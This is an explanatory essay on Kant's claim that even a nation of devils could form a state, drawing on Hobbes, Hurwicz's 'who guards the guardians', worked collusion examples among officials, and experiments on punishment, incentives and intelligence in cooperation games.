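Intelligence should give the devils more foresight. A devil who cares little about later losses will cheat where a more far-sighted one would not. Suppose the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma is 0.8, but a player values each round only half as much as the one before. He then effectively weights the next round at 0.4, which is below the 0.5 that cooperation requires, so he defects. Better foresight would help here if he also had the patience to act on it. But foresight also lets players reason backwards from a known last round and defect from the start.

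Intelligence also affects the chance of detection, because clever offenders leave fewer traces and clever investigators find more of them. The fine needed to deter offenders therefore depends on which side gains more from the extra intelligence. If offenders learn to cut their chance of detection from one in two to one in four, the fine has to double from about 31 tokens to about 62. If investigators improve just as quickly, it can stay the same.

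A devil does not need to hide if he can find a loophole, an action that fits the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. For example, a household on the private road might pay its £100 into the repair fund and then bill the fund £100 for sweeping its own drive. The neighbours can all see this, but if no rule forbids it, the household is not fined, however heavy the penalty for not paying. Lawmakers can add a rule against each new trick, but Bentham warned that the more detailed the provisions are, the less likely people are to remember any one of them, and a provision that nobody remembers does no good. More intelligent devils could remember a longer code, but they could also search it more thoroughly for gaps.

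Devils could use their intelligence to design better rules, such as the contract that makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does, but they could also use it to form coalitions that collude against the others. Suppose that four of the seven players in the public goods game pass a law that exempts themselves and fines the other three for withholding. To avoid the fines, the three contribute all 60 of their tokens, the pot grows to 96, and each of the seven players receives 13.7. The four also keep their original 20, so they end with 33.7 each, slightly more than the 32 they would get if everyone contributed. The other three end with only 13.7 each, although they would have had 20 with no law.

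Earlier in *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. His reply to the Foole about gaining a kingdom by rebellion depends on this equality. A rebel no cleverer than his neighbours can't reasonably expect to defeat them all, but a far more intelligent one might rightly expect to succeed.

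## Who makes and enforces the law if everyone is selfish?

Fines and contracts work only if somebody writes the rules, judges the cases and collects the money honestly. In a nation of devils, the legislators, judges and police are devils too. Kant had described this problem eleven years before *Perpetual Peace* and concluded that nobody could completely solve it.

### The master who needs a master

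In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant wrote that man is an animal who needs a master when he lives among others of his kind. As a rational being he wants a law that limits everyone's freedom, but his selfishness tempts him to exempt himself where he can. (Kant later described the devils in very similar words.) Man therefore needs a master who will break his will and make him obey. But the master can only come from the human race, so he is also an animal who needs a master.

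Kant argues that a group of rulers would be no better than one, because each will abuse his freedom unless someone above him enforces the law. The highest master would have to be "just in himself, and yet a man". Kant concludes that a complete solution is impossible, since nothing perfectly straight can be built from wood as crooked as man.

A page earlier, Kant makes a more hopeful comparison, between citizens and trees in a forest. The trees grow straight because they compete for air and sunlight and so force each other upwards, while a tree on its own grows crooked. Resistance from neighbours can straighten citizens in the same way. Kant does not extend the comparison to rulers, but a ruler without equals seems to be in the position of the lone tree.

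Kant can't easily give anyone equal power to check the ruler, because he thinks a just constitution has to combine freedom with "irresistible power". The ruler could not protect people from a faction strong enough to resist him. But nobody can make a ruler with irresistible power keep the law.

Kant leaves room for a partial solution. In a sentence of the German original, *Idee zu einer allgemeinen Geschichte in weltbürgerlicher Absicht*, that is missing from the English translation, he writes that nature requires us only to approximate the ideal. He thinks even this will come late, because people need a correct idea of the constitution, long experience and, above all, a good will ready to accept it. Yet in 1795 he wrote that even devils, who have no good will, could solve the problem of setting up a state.

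### Do the rulers have to be moral?

In a 2009 essay quoted by Beade, Guyer argued that Kant did not change his mind. Subjects need no moral motive, because the state can threaten them with punishment. But nobody can threaten the rulers, so only their own morality can make them rule justly. In his 2024 book, Guyer adds that devils could work out the solution like a mathematical problem, but only moral politicians would put it into practice, because they are willing to sacrifice some of their advantage.

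One traditional remedy is to divide power among several people. This fits David Hume's maxim that constitution-makers should suppose every man to be a knave. Guyer doubts that this is enough, because the legislature, the executive and the courts each have someone at the top with no superior. Kant also gives the executive sole control of force. The legislature may depose a corrupt ruler but may not punish him. Guyer concludes that clever and selfish politicians can pervert even the best institutions.

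Beade agrees that Kant did not change his mind, but she thinks Guyer has treated two problems as one, that of the perfect republic and that of the state in general. She argues that if a republic needed moral rulers, people would have to give up hope of ever having a republic, because rulers have the same selfish inclinations as everyone else. Kant also says in *Perpetual Peace* that power inevitably spoils the free judgement of reason. On her reading, the devils need only a legitimate state founded on republican principles.

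Guyer and Beade also disagree about whose good will Kant was asking for in 1784. Guyer thinks he meant the good will of the rulers, while Beade thinks he meant that of the community's members. Kant does not specify. A king has to accept limits on his power, but his subjects also have to accept the constitution that sets those limits.

Appendix I of *Perpetual Peace* supports Beade's view of how states begin. Kant writes that a people does not have a common will merely because each person would like to live under a free constitution. Somebody has to unite them by force, and Kant hardly expects a man who has made a nation out of a horde of savages to let them choose their own constitution, so a state can exist without a moral founder.

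But Beade wants the devils' state to be republican in principle. Kant remarks in the Appendix that only a moral politician would think of a truly republican constitution, which counts against her view. Such a politician makes it his principle to correct faults in the constitution as soon as he can, even against his own interests. He may wait if hasty reform would bring anarchy, and in the meantime he can govern in a republican spirit under a constitution that is still despotic.

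Kant's political moralist, the opposite of his moral politician, constructs a morality to suit his own political purposes. Kant attributes three maxims to such politicians: seize power first and justify it later, deny responsibility for any harm, and divide your opponents so that you can rule them. A politician who follows these maxims is one of the devils holding office, and he makes little effort to hide it. Kant writes that great powers feel shame only before other great powers, and are ashamed of these maxims only when they fail.

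Kant's formula describes devils who secretly exempt themselves from the law. It doesn't cover this man, who exempts himself openly, like the baron who collects tolls. Kant observes in Appendix II that a sufficiently powerful person doesn't need to conceal his plans, however unjust they are.

Guyer's division of labour does not quite fit the text either. In the First Supplement, the devils work out the solution, and their conflict also makes them submit to coercive laws. In the Appendix, people without morality do not even think of a republic. Together, these passages suggest that selfish beings could set up a state and obey it, but would not set out to make it a republic.

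A nation of devils might still end up with a republican government. The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld points out in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) that Kant expected self-interest to push despotic states towards republican government even where good will was lacking. A despot goes to war lightly because his subjects bear the burdens, but those burdens can eventually break the state and create an opening for reform. In *Kant's Theory of Peace* (2006), Kleingeld adds that, in Kant's preferred account of the French Revolution, Louis XVI handed sovereignty to the people when he turned to them for money. Kant had also argued in 1784 that a ruler who restricts his subjects' freedom damages trade, which weakens his state against its rivals.

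A ruler can face pressure from people who are not above him. Guyer's argument allows for little such pressure, partly because Kant denied that subjects have a right to rebel. In a 1793 essay, Kant reasoned that if the people could judge their ruler, someone would have to decide between them and him, and that person would be another head above the head of state. Guyer notes that adding further heads leads to an infinite regress. Kant leaves the people only the "freedom of the pen", the right to complain publicly about injustice.

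But this argument is about what subjects have a right to do. Devils would care only whether a rebellion would succeed, not whether they had a right to rebel. Their ruler would know this, so fear of rebellion might give him a selfish reason to obey the law.

### Guarding the guardians

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon thinks it ridiculous that a guardian should need a guard. Leonid Hurwicz discussed Juvenal's question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He shared the economics prize for mechanism design, the study of how to design rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result.

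Hurwicz's lecture begins by rejecting the claim, sometimes made by economists, that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only his own strategy. In the public goods game with seven players, for example, a fine of 16 tokens that is sure to be imposed makes everyone contribute, because withholding gains a player only 15.4.

Hurwicz objects that this calculation includes only the legal moves. A player could withhold his tokens and give the fine collector 8 of them in exchange for not being fined. He would then be 7.4 tokens better off than if he had contributed, and the collector would be 8 better off than if he had passed the fine on to the treasury. Hurwicz calls the game that includes every feasible move, legal or illegal, the "true game". Enforcement succeeds only if the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones.

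The collector therefore needs a supervisor, that supervisor needs another, and so on. Hurwicz remarks that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". He still thinks enforcement is possible, because in practice people enforce many rules fairly well.

Sometimes no guard is necessary. Some car parks have devices that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, and a driver can't bribe them. In other cases the regress stops at someone honest. Hurwicz's "intervenors" are people whose own standards rule out corruption and who have enough power or prestige to discourage it in others. He thinks they may be rare but do exist. They resemble Kant's moral politicians, and Clohesy's patient lawgiver would be one of them, but a nation of devils has none.

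Hurwicz's other examples rely on self-interest. In one, the members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting that led to arrests and prosecutions. These officials were not elected, but the sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption. Hurwicz thinks it reasonable to believe that they acted from rational self-interest.

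Voters can also end the regress. Suppose the police and their supervisors are corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. Citizens who suffer from the corruption can vote the supervisors out, which gives the next ones a reason to control the police. The police in turn guard the voters, so each group has another group guarding it.

This arrangement is strong partly because there are many voters. A treasurer who steals £90 could share it with two colleagues, but if he had to share it with 10,000 voters, they would get less than a penny each. Kant seems not to have considered this in 1784. The English translation mentions a group of "elected persons", but the German word, *auserlesen*, means only that somebody selected them, and Kant does not suggest that the people might dismiss them.

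Selfish voters are imperfect guardians, however. One vote rarely decides an election, so a devil has little reason to study his supervisor's record and would rather leave that work to others, which makes him a second-order free rider. Officials may also cheat when they count the votes. And supervisors who rob a minority can share the proceeds with the majority, as when four players passed a law at the expense of the other three.

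### Three officials and a treasury

Hurwicz also suggests that guards could watch one another in a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. He says the circle works if watching a guard makes that guard honest. But selfish guards may not bother to watch, or may prefer a share of the treasure. An example with invented figures can show when each would happen.

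Suppose a treasurer holds a town's money. An auditor checks the treasurer, a magistrate checks the auditor, and the treasurer checks the magistrate. Each has left a £100 bond with an honest bank in another town. The bank keeps a man's bond if somebody proves that he stole from the town or covered up a theft, and a thief also has to return the money. The treasurer has a chance to steal £90. For the moment, reporting an offence costs £5 in time and trouble and earns nothing.

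In this case the circle fails. If the magistrate ignores a cover-up, only the treasurer can report him, and the treasurer would have to reveal his own theft to do so. The magistrate therefore stays silent and saves £5. The auditor foresees this, so he stays silent too, and the treasurer takes the £90. Although someone watches every official in the circle, the checks on any particular theft eventually lead back to the thief.

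Now suppose the bank uses the guilty officials' bonds to pay £50, after expenses, to an auditor or magistrate who reports the others. The auditor gets £50 for reporting the treasurer and nothing for staying silent, so he will report. The treasurer would then lose both the £90 and his bond, so he does better not to steal, and mutual monitoring works in this case without good will.

The treasurer might offer to share the money. He has to buy the silence of both colleagues, because the magistrate can report the auditor for covering up the theft. Each will want at least the £50 he could get from the bank, and the treasurer can't pay £100 out of £90. If the reward were only £20, he could give each of them £30 and keep £30 himself, and all three would do better by colluding. For a single theft, the officials therefore have room to collude only if:

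amount stolen > 2 × reward

Even then, the officials have to trust each other. Suppose the reward is £20 and the auditor has accepted a £30 bribe. If the magistrate reports him, the auditor loses the £30 and his £100 bond. If the auditor goes to the bank first, he is sure of the £20. If he thinks there is more than about one chance in thirteen that the magistrate will report him, staying silent is worth less than £20 on average, so he should go to the bank. Suspicion among devils can therefore help enforce the law even when the bribe is larger than the reward.

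Collusion becomes easier if the officials stay in office together. Suppose the treasurer can steal £90 every year and the three officials split it equally. A £50 reward would persuade the auditor to report a single theft, since his share is only £30, but reporting it now also means giving up £30 in every later year. If the chance of another year together is above 0.4, he expects more than £50 in total from staying silent. At 0.8 he expects £150, and at 0.9 he expects £300, which is more than the bank could pay him from the other two officials' bonds. The repeated dealings that can keep two devils honest with each other without a court can therefore also help three officials collude against the town.

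The town could replace all three officials every year, so that no group could expect a second theft. A £50 reward would then be enough again. The town could also limit how much the treasurer controls at one time. If he could take £900 at once, he could offer his colleagues £300 each, more than any reward the bank could pay from the bonds. High rewards also make it worthwhile to forge evidence against an honest colleague, so the bank has to be able to tell good evidence from bad.

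The example also assumes that the treasurer can't bribe the bank. The bank's managers might be honest only because they would otherwise lose their other customers, so they don't need good will either. But the three officials can't control one another without somebody outside the circle who can pay and punish them, and who does better by doing so honestly. The voters have a similar role in Hurwicz's lecture, as does whoever promoted the officials behind the sting.

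### States have no master

States have no outside bank to hold bonds as security for their good conduct. In 1784, Kant proposed the same remedy for states as for individuals. States should form a league with a "united power" and common laws, so that even the smallest state could rely on the league for its security.

By 1795 Kant was recommending a weaker arrangement. In the second definitive article of *Perpetual Peace*, he calls for a voluntary league that can't coerce its members. He still says that reason demands a world republic with binding laws, but because states don't want one, he accepts a league as a substitute, with a constant danger that war will break out.

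Many commentators think Kant contradicts himself here, since he often condemned lowering a moral demand merely because others are unwilling to meet it. Kleingeld argues that he did not give up the demand. On her reading, the league is a first step towards a world federation with coercive powers, which states must eventually join by choice.

Her explanation depends on a difference between individuals and states. Individuals in a lawless condition have no legal order to lose, so Kant thinks even a despotic state is an improvement for them. States already have their own laws. If some states could force others into a federation, the strongest would set the terms, and the federation might well be less just than the states it absorbed. For example, a small republic could lose its elected legislature to a large despotism.

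According to Kleingeld, this danger is not Kant's main reason. If it were, he should have allowed strong republics to force despotic states to join, and he did not. She thinks his main concern was the autonomy of the citizens, who should make their own laws together. People who want to get rid of their despot may not want to live under a foreign power's idea of justice.

Kant also feared a "universal monarchy", in which one state absorbs all the others. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so the result would be a soulless despotism that collapses into anarchy. Kleingeld points out that this is an objection to conquest and doesn't apply to a federation of willing members. But in 1797 Kant doubted that even a federation could govern the whole world and protect every member. He concluded that states could only keep moving closer to perpetual peace.

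The political writer Friedrich Gentz objected in 1800 that states keep a voluntary treaty only while none of them has both the will and the power to break it, and that they would then have had peace without it. Kleingeld replies that a permanent congress gives states a place to bring complaints and find a mediator, so they don't have to make new arrangements for every quarrel. It could prevent some wars and shorten others, and its failures are easier to see than its successes.

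This is a good defence of having a league, but it doesn't address Gentz's case of a state that wants to break the treaty and can. Kleingeld accepts that Kant did not think self-interest alone could make peace secure. Kant hoped that fewer wars would leave states more money for education and more opportunity for political reform, and that people would gradually come to see peace as a duty. At one point he expected the process to take thousands of years.

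Kant expects selfishness to achieve less between states than inside one, though he does not call states devils. Trade and the cost of war may push states towards peace, but he does not claim that these pressures will put them under a common court. This implies a limit to his claim about devils. If some are so powerful that nobody can coerce them, selfishness may lead them to an agreement, but it can't be relied on to make them keep it.

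Kant also doubts that the weak can restrain the strong by joining together. In Appendix II, he considers whether smaller states may attack a growing power before it has harmed them. He answers that if they announced this policy, the great power would strike first. He adds that their alliance would be a feeble defence against a state that knew how to divide its enemies.

A single devil who had become much stronger than the others would present the same practical difficulty. But Kant's moral objection to coercing states would not apply to him, because he has no citizens whose laws the others would override. In Kant's view, individuals may force someone who lives among them either to join them under a common law or to leave them alone. The other devils would be entitled to do this to him, but they would have to do it before he became too strong.

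## Can penalties keep order among people without good will?

Experimental economists can partly test Kant's claim that order does not depend on morality. They put people in a social dilemma with real money, let them punish one another, and record who obeys and who punishes. The participants have mixed motives, so a group that keeps order supports Kant only if selfish members could have done the same.

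### Choosing to live under penalties

In 2006, the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in which people chose whether to live under penalties. Gürerk's *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007) gives the details. The 84 participants played a public goods game for 30 rounds, choosing between two groups at the start of each round. One group had a sanctioning institution, which let members reward or punish one another for what they contributed, and the other did not. Each participant then had 20 money units to keep or put into the group's common pot. Members of the sanctioning group saw what each other member had contributed and could spend up to 20 more units on sanctions. Each unit spent on punishing someone took 3 units from them, and each unit spent on rewarding someone gave them 1. If everyone contributed everything and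 nobody punished, each person ended the round with 52 units, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

Most people avoided the penalties at first. Only 37% joined the sanctioning group in the first round, and they earned less than the others (38.1 units on average, against 44.4) because they did so much punishing. But contributions in the other group soon fell, and from the fifth round someone who contributed heavily under sanctions earned more than a free rider outside. People moved to where the money was. In the last round, 93% chose the sanctioning group and contributed 19.4 of their 20 units on average, while those in the other group contributed nothing. (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later repeated the design with language models.)

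Many of the newcomers to the sanctioning group look like Kant's good citizens who are not good people. About 27% of them went from contributing nothing to contributing everything between one round and the next, which is hardly enough time to acquire a good will.

Gürerk also tested punishment and reward separately. A group that could only punish did as well as one that could do both, but contributions fell to a low level in a group that could only reward. In another version, he told participants beforehand how earlier groups had done. These participants were more willing to join the punishing group, and they reached full cooperation sooner and with less punishment. This fits Kant's parenthesis about understanding rather well, since people accepted the penalties more readily once they knew what the penalties led to.

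### Who does the punishing?

The sanctioning group had no police, so its members had to punish at their own expense, and each could save money by leaving the punishment to the others.

Devils probably wouldn't have cooperated here. In a round that everyone knows is the last, punishing a free rider can't improve his later conduct, so no devil would pay to do it. With no punishment to fear, no devil would contribute either. The earlier rounds would then fail by the same backward reasoning that ruins cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each devil would earn 40 units a round instead of 52.

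The group succeeded because some people punished anyway. In the first round, about 13% of all participants both contributed at least 15 units and paid to punish those who had contributed little. Newcomers copied them, and 63% of people who switched to the sanctioning group began punishing at once, although they would have earned more by contributing and leaving the punishment to others. Punishers lost less as cheating became rare, and in the last ten rounds, heavy contributors who punished earned 98.7% as much as those who didn't. But the early punishers, whose example the newcomers needed, lost a good deal.

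People who punish free riders might hope to gain later from a better-behaved group. Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, describes an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter that removes this motive by reshuffling the groups, so that a punisher never benefits from the offender's reform. Low contributors still responded strongly to punishment. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Fehr and Gaechter (2003) report that people punish even when it costs them money and brings no material gain, and that cooperation flourishes when they can punish and breaks down when they can't. The evidence suggests that anger and similar feelings towards free riders are the immediate cause of the punishment.

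Anger is not good will in Kant's sense, because someone who punishes a cheat out of anger is not acting from duty. So these experiments leave open whether order needs good will. But order in these groups did depend on a motive other than self-interest, and Kant's devils have no such motive. The people being punished could be entirely selfish. This is close to Guyer's view that subjects can be selfish but rulers can't, except that here the people who couldn't be purely selfish were ordinary members who got angry at cheats.

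### Paying people to punish

A state can hire people to enforce the law instead of relying on angry volunteers. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, tested what happens when punishers profit from punishing. One player received $20 and either kept it or split it equally with a second player. A third player could then take $5 or $10 from the first. When the punisher earned a bonus for each deduction, people shared less often than with no punisher. An unpaid punisher made no significant difference in this one-round version.

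In a repeated version, the bonus was 5 cents. Paid punishers took money from 72% of those who kept everything, compared with 51% for unpaid punishers. But they also took money from 23% of those who had shared fairly, compared with 8% for unpaid punishers. Sharing fell as soon as paid punishers arrived, before anyone had experienced their decisions. Alam and Rai conclude that payment undermines the message of punishment, because people can no longer tell whether the punisher objects to selfishness or just wants the bonus.

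A devil would consider only the money and ignore the message. If those rates held for the $10 deduction, a player facing a paid punisher would average $12.80 by keeping the money and $7.70 by sharing it. A devil would therefore keep it, as he would under an unpaid punisher. The penalties were too small to deter a purely selfish player, so the experiment can't show that paid police would fail among devils. It does show that a moderate penalty can work less well on people when they distrust the person who imposes it.

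A legal remedy worked best. In another experiment, Alam and Rai told some players that punishers could take money only from those who had kept everything. Sharing rose, and it rose most where the punishers were paid. A nation of devils would need such a rule even more, because its officers would all be working for the bonus. Somebody would also have to enforce the rule against those officers. The experiment needed no enforcer because the game didn't let punishers take money from anyone else.

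### Punishing the people who contribute

Unpaid punishers can also choose the wrong targets. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the same public goods game. Groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Players could spend one token to deduct three from another player, and nobody learned who had punished them.

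Students punished free riders to a fairly similar degree everywhere. But in some cities they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. When punishment was possible, students contributed an average of 18 of their 20 tokens in Boston, where antisocial punishment was rare, and 5.7 in Athens, where it was common. Without punishment, the averages were much closer, at 9.3 tokens in Boston and 6.4 in Athens. In five of the 16 cities, the chance to punish made no significant difference to cooperation.

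Revenge probably explains much of this. People who were punished in one round tended to punish contributors more in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the natural suspects. Contributing less then carries less risk, because contributing more might not stop the punishment. Fatigue or distraction may make antisocial punishment worse. In *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) had players memorise numbers during a similar game. The harder memory task led to more antisocial punishment but did not change the punishment of free riders.

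Kant's selfish devils would behave better than these students in one respect, since they wouldn't spend a token on revenge that brought them nothing. A spiteful devil might spend it just to see another player lose. If he enjoys each token the other player loses half as much as gaining one himself, taking away 3 tokens is worth 1.5 to him and costs him only 1. Cheap penalties therefore make it easier to act on spite, and a constitution that lets everyone punish everyone else depends on there being little spite.

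Some people punish those who cooperate, and Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the harm this does to cooperation is one reason modern societies discourage revenge and leave punishment to the state. They also found less of this antisocial punishment in countries with a stronger rule of law, and in countries where more people condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Informal punishment therefore seems to work best alongside good courts, and may be a poor substitute for them.

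### How much depends on the design?

Even well-aimed penalties can leave a group worse off. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of a public goods game at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk. They ran 360 versions, half with punishment and half without, with 7,100 people. In the first 320 versions, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But once the researchers subtracted the losses from punishment, groups with punishment achieved 63% of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 71% for groups without it.

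The effect of punishment varied enormously around these averages. In a second set of games, each repeated several times, punishment raised the figure from 63% to 81% in one setting and cut it from 72% to 40% in another. Communication mattered most and consistently made punishment more effective. Longer games helped only if the players could talk. The cost and severity of the punishment, which economists have studied a great deal, barely helped predict the result.

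Talk might help devils too, at least in a game with many rounds. Two devils who are each waiting for a sign that the other will cooperate could give that sign themselves. Groups can also learn from earlier groups. In Baum and Richerson's *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025), successive groups of ten students passed on written advice or a few experienced members, and the groups became better at coordinating their punishment of defectors. But devils would be more suspicious of the advice, since its writers might profit from misleading them.

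Kant relied on a knowledge of nature's mechanism that is harder to acquire than he implies. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict how well groups would do under punishment. The academics did no better than the public, and nobody in either group beat a fairly simple statistical model fitted to the earlier games. People also choose badly for themselves. When Alam and Rai told second players to maximise their own earnings and let them pick a punisher, they chose paid punishers most often. The model's success suggests that someone could learn the mechanism by trying many constitutions and recording the results, but a people founding a state can usually try only one at a time.

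### Do good institutions produce good morals?

Kant expected a good constitution to improve a people's morals. Gürerk's results offer little support for this. When people moved from the group with sanctions to the one without, 71% cut their contributions, and 17% went from contributing everything to contributing nothing. Perhaps they did so only because they expected their new group to free-ride, but they still didn't keep the habit of contributing.

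Penalties may even make people's motives worse. Against Hume's maxim, Bowles cites the economist Bruno Frey's warning that a constitution for knaves may produce knaves. The best-known example comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, at six of them for parents who collected their children late. These six centres averaged 8 late collections each per week before the fine, about 16 while it was in force, and nearly 19 after they dropped it. The other four centres, which had no fine, went from 10 to about 8 over the same period.

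Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations for why more parents came late after the fine was introduced and kept coming late after it was removed. The first, which many people accept, is that the fine destroyed the parents' sense of obligation. Parents who had been reluctant to exploit a teacher's kindness now thought they were buying a service, and they still thought so when the price fell to nothing. The second explanation works even if every parent is perfectly selfish. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents had feared that the centre might do something drastic, such as expel the child. Parents learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, less than the price of an hour of babysitting, and they still knew that the centre was lenient after the fine was removed.

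The data were not enough to show which explanation was right. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) found the same rise in lateness at another set of fined centres, and this time lateness rose further after the fine ended. The increase was greatest among families who had already been late most often. This may slightly favour the selfish explanation, since those families presumably had the fewest scruples to lose. In online surveys about a similar day care, people said that a fine would make them more punctual, but their predictions are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour.

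Bowles reviewed 41 experiments and found that incentives usually weakened moral motives, though in a few cases they strengthened them. In rural Colombia, villagers played a game about how much wood to take from a shared forest. Those who could talk to one another took less. Others faced a modest fine for taking too much, and after a couple of restrained rounds they took almost as much as selfish players would. In another experiment, incentives worked very well while they lasted, but people who had played under them later contributed 26% less than people who had never had incentives. At least over the short span of an experiment, this is the opposite of what Kant expected.

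The effect of a penalty seems to depend a good deal on what it implies about the person imposing it. Bowles describes a game in which an investor sent money to a trustee, who could send some back, and the investor could threaten to fine the trustee for returning too little. The threat reduced repayments by 8% when the investor demanded an equal share of the gains and by 38% when he demanded most of them. A law that binds everyone equally might therefore harm people's motives less than one that enriches whoever made it, which is a point in favour of Kant's republic.

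Penalties can also reassure people who are already willing to cooperate. In an experiment at Hokkaido University, students contributed more when they knew that others would be punished for not cooperating, even though their own incentives stayed the same. Bowles thinks they wanted to cooperate but didn't want others to take advantage of them. A reliable court likewise lets decent people act decently without being ruined by it, and their children may then see that honesty is rewarded. Kant left out this mechanism, which would not work on devils because they have no wish to act decently.

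*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polania-Reyes, 2012) surveyed 50 experiments and again found that incentives displaced social preferences more often than they reinforced them. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) describes earlier evidence on payments for conservation as mixed. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports that, among 513 vaccine-hesitant adults, one in seven would have accepted a COVID-19 vaccine without payment but refused it when asked to consider a payment. That study concerns rewards rather than penalties, and the mention of money also made people think the vaccine was less safe. As at the day-care centres, an incentive can change people's beliefs as well as their values.

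### From a game to a state

Unlike historians, researchers who run laboratory games can change a single rule and keep everything else the same, so they can show that the rule caused the change in conduct. Someone who compares Denmark with a badly governed country can't separate the effect of the courts from that of the citizens who built them. The direction of cause is also unclear in the link between the rule of law and antisocial punishment, since good courts may make people less vengeful, or less vengeful people may find it easier to keep good courts.

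But the games leave out most of what makes devils hard to govern. Members of Gürerk's sanctioning group saw exactly what everyone had contributed, so nobody could exempt himself in secret, which is what Kant's devil most wants to do. The software collected every penalty, and players could not bribe it, seize the common pot or rewrite the rules. Anyone who disliked one group could leave it for the other at the start of the next round. In Hurwicz's terms, the experimenters acted as honest guardians, which a nation of devils would lack, and removed nearly all the illegal moves from the true game.

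The small stakes in these experiments also make the results harder to apply to a state. A participant can express anger at a free rider by giving up a few tokens to punish him, but a witness who testifies against a violent neighbour could be killed. Fewer people might be willing to punish others at that risk, and the temptation to break the law would often be greater too. But a state can impose much heavier penalties than any laboratory could, and the failure of a 10-shekel fine is little evidence of how well those would work.

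The experiments are also short, which matters most for Kant's hope about morals. Bowles compares acquiring new preferences to acquiring an accent, a slow process that involves upbringing, schooling and imitation. An experiment that lasts a few hours can show how people adjust to a new rule, but Kant was thinking of a people who grow up under one.

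## Do more intelligent people cooperate more?

Kant left open whether more understanding would make his devils easier or harder to govern. Researchers can study the question in people by measuring their intelligence, grouping them by it and seeing which groups manage to cooperate.

### Sorting people by intelligence

The economists Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos tested this with students at the University of Warwick in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016, published in a journal in 2019). On one day the students took the Raven test, which asks people to complete patterns of shapes. On another day, higher and lower scorers played a repeated game in separate sessions. Nobody told them how the groups had been formed, and only one or two of the roughly 100 people asked afterwards guessed.

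The students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 48 points in a round if both cooperated and 25 if both defected, while a lone defector got 50 and his partner 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so a partnership lasted four rounds on average. Everyone then got a new partner, and this continued for 45 minutes.

With these payoffs, two players who always cooperated could each expect 192 points. A player who always defected, against a partner who cooperated once and then retaliated, could expect 125. A player who cooperated in the first round and met a constant defector lost only 13 points compared with defecting from the start. Opening with cooperation therefore had the higher expected payoff for anyone who thought at least one partner in six would do the same.

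Both groups began by cooperating at about the same rate, but over time the higher scorers came to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time and the lower scorers about 40%. Proto and colleagues estimated that in the last five partnerships, about 4% of the higher scorers always defected, compared with 44% of the lower scorers. Always defecting was a mistake even among other lower scorers. A lower scorer could expect about 29 points a round from it, compared with about 36 from cooperating until his partner defected.

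The higher scorers decided faster, so they fitted more rounds into the 45 minutes and had more practice. That explains only part of the gap. When the researchers compared the groups after the same number of rounds, 21% of the higher scorers and 43% of the lower scorers always defected.

The higher scorers don't seem to have been nicer people. The two groups made similar first choices and gave similar answers when asked whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. Proto and colleagues sorted other students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. The more agreeable groups started out about ten percentage points more cooperative, but the difference mostly faded. Agreeableness is surely closer to good will in Kant's sense than skill at completing patterns is, though it isn't the same thing, and it raised cooperation less in the long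 run. Conscientious students cooperated less, apparently because the cautious ones did not want to risk a partner's defection.

In 2008 the economist Garett Jones pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from many universities. He found that students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their school's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test (quoted in Collins, *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*). This is weaker evidence than the later Warwick experiment, because a school's average is a poor guide to the scores of the students who played. Schools with high scores may also have richer students, or students who know one another better.

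### Knowing the rule and keeping to it

Most of the gap at Warwick arose because lower scorers were more likely to defect after a round in which both partners had cooperated. The difference was small each time, but a defection usually provoked retaliation, and the damage accumulated. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which a person can state the rule he is meant to follow but fails to apply it.

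In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) studied the mistakes that 214 people in Heidelberg made in repeated games. They worked out which strategy best fitted each player's choices and counted the departures from it. In an error of action, the player knows where he is in his strategy but makes the wrong move. In an error of transition, he loses track, for example by forgetting that his partner has just defected. When the groups played separately, the lower scorers on the intelligence test made errors of action 7.1% of the time and the higher scorers 2.8%. Errors of transition were rarer, at 2.7% and 1.5%.

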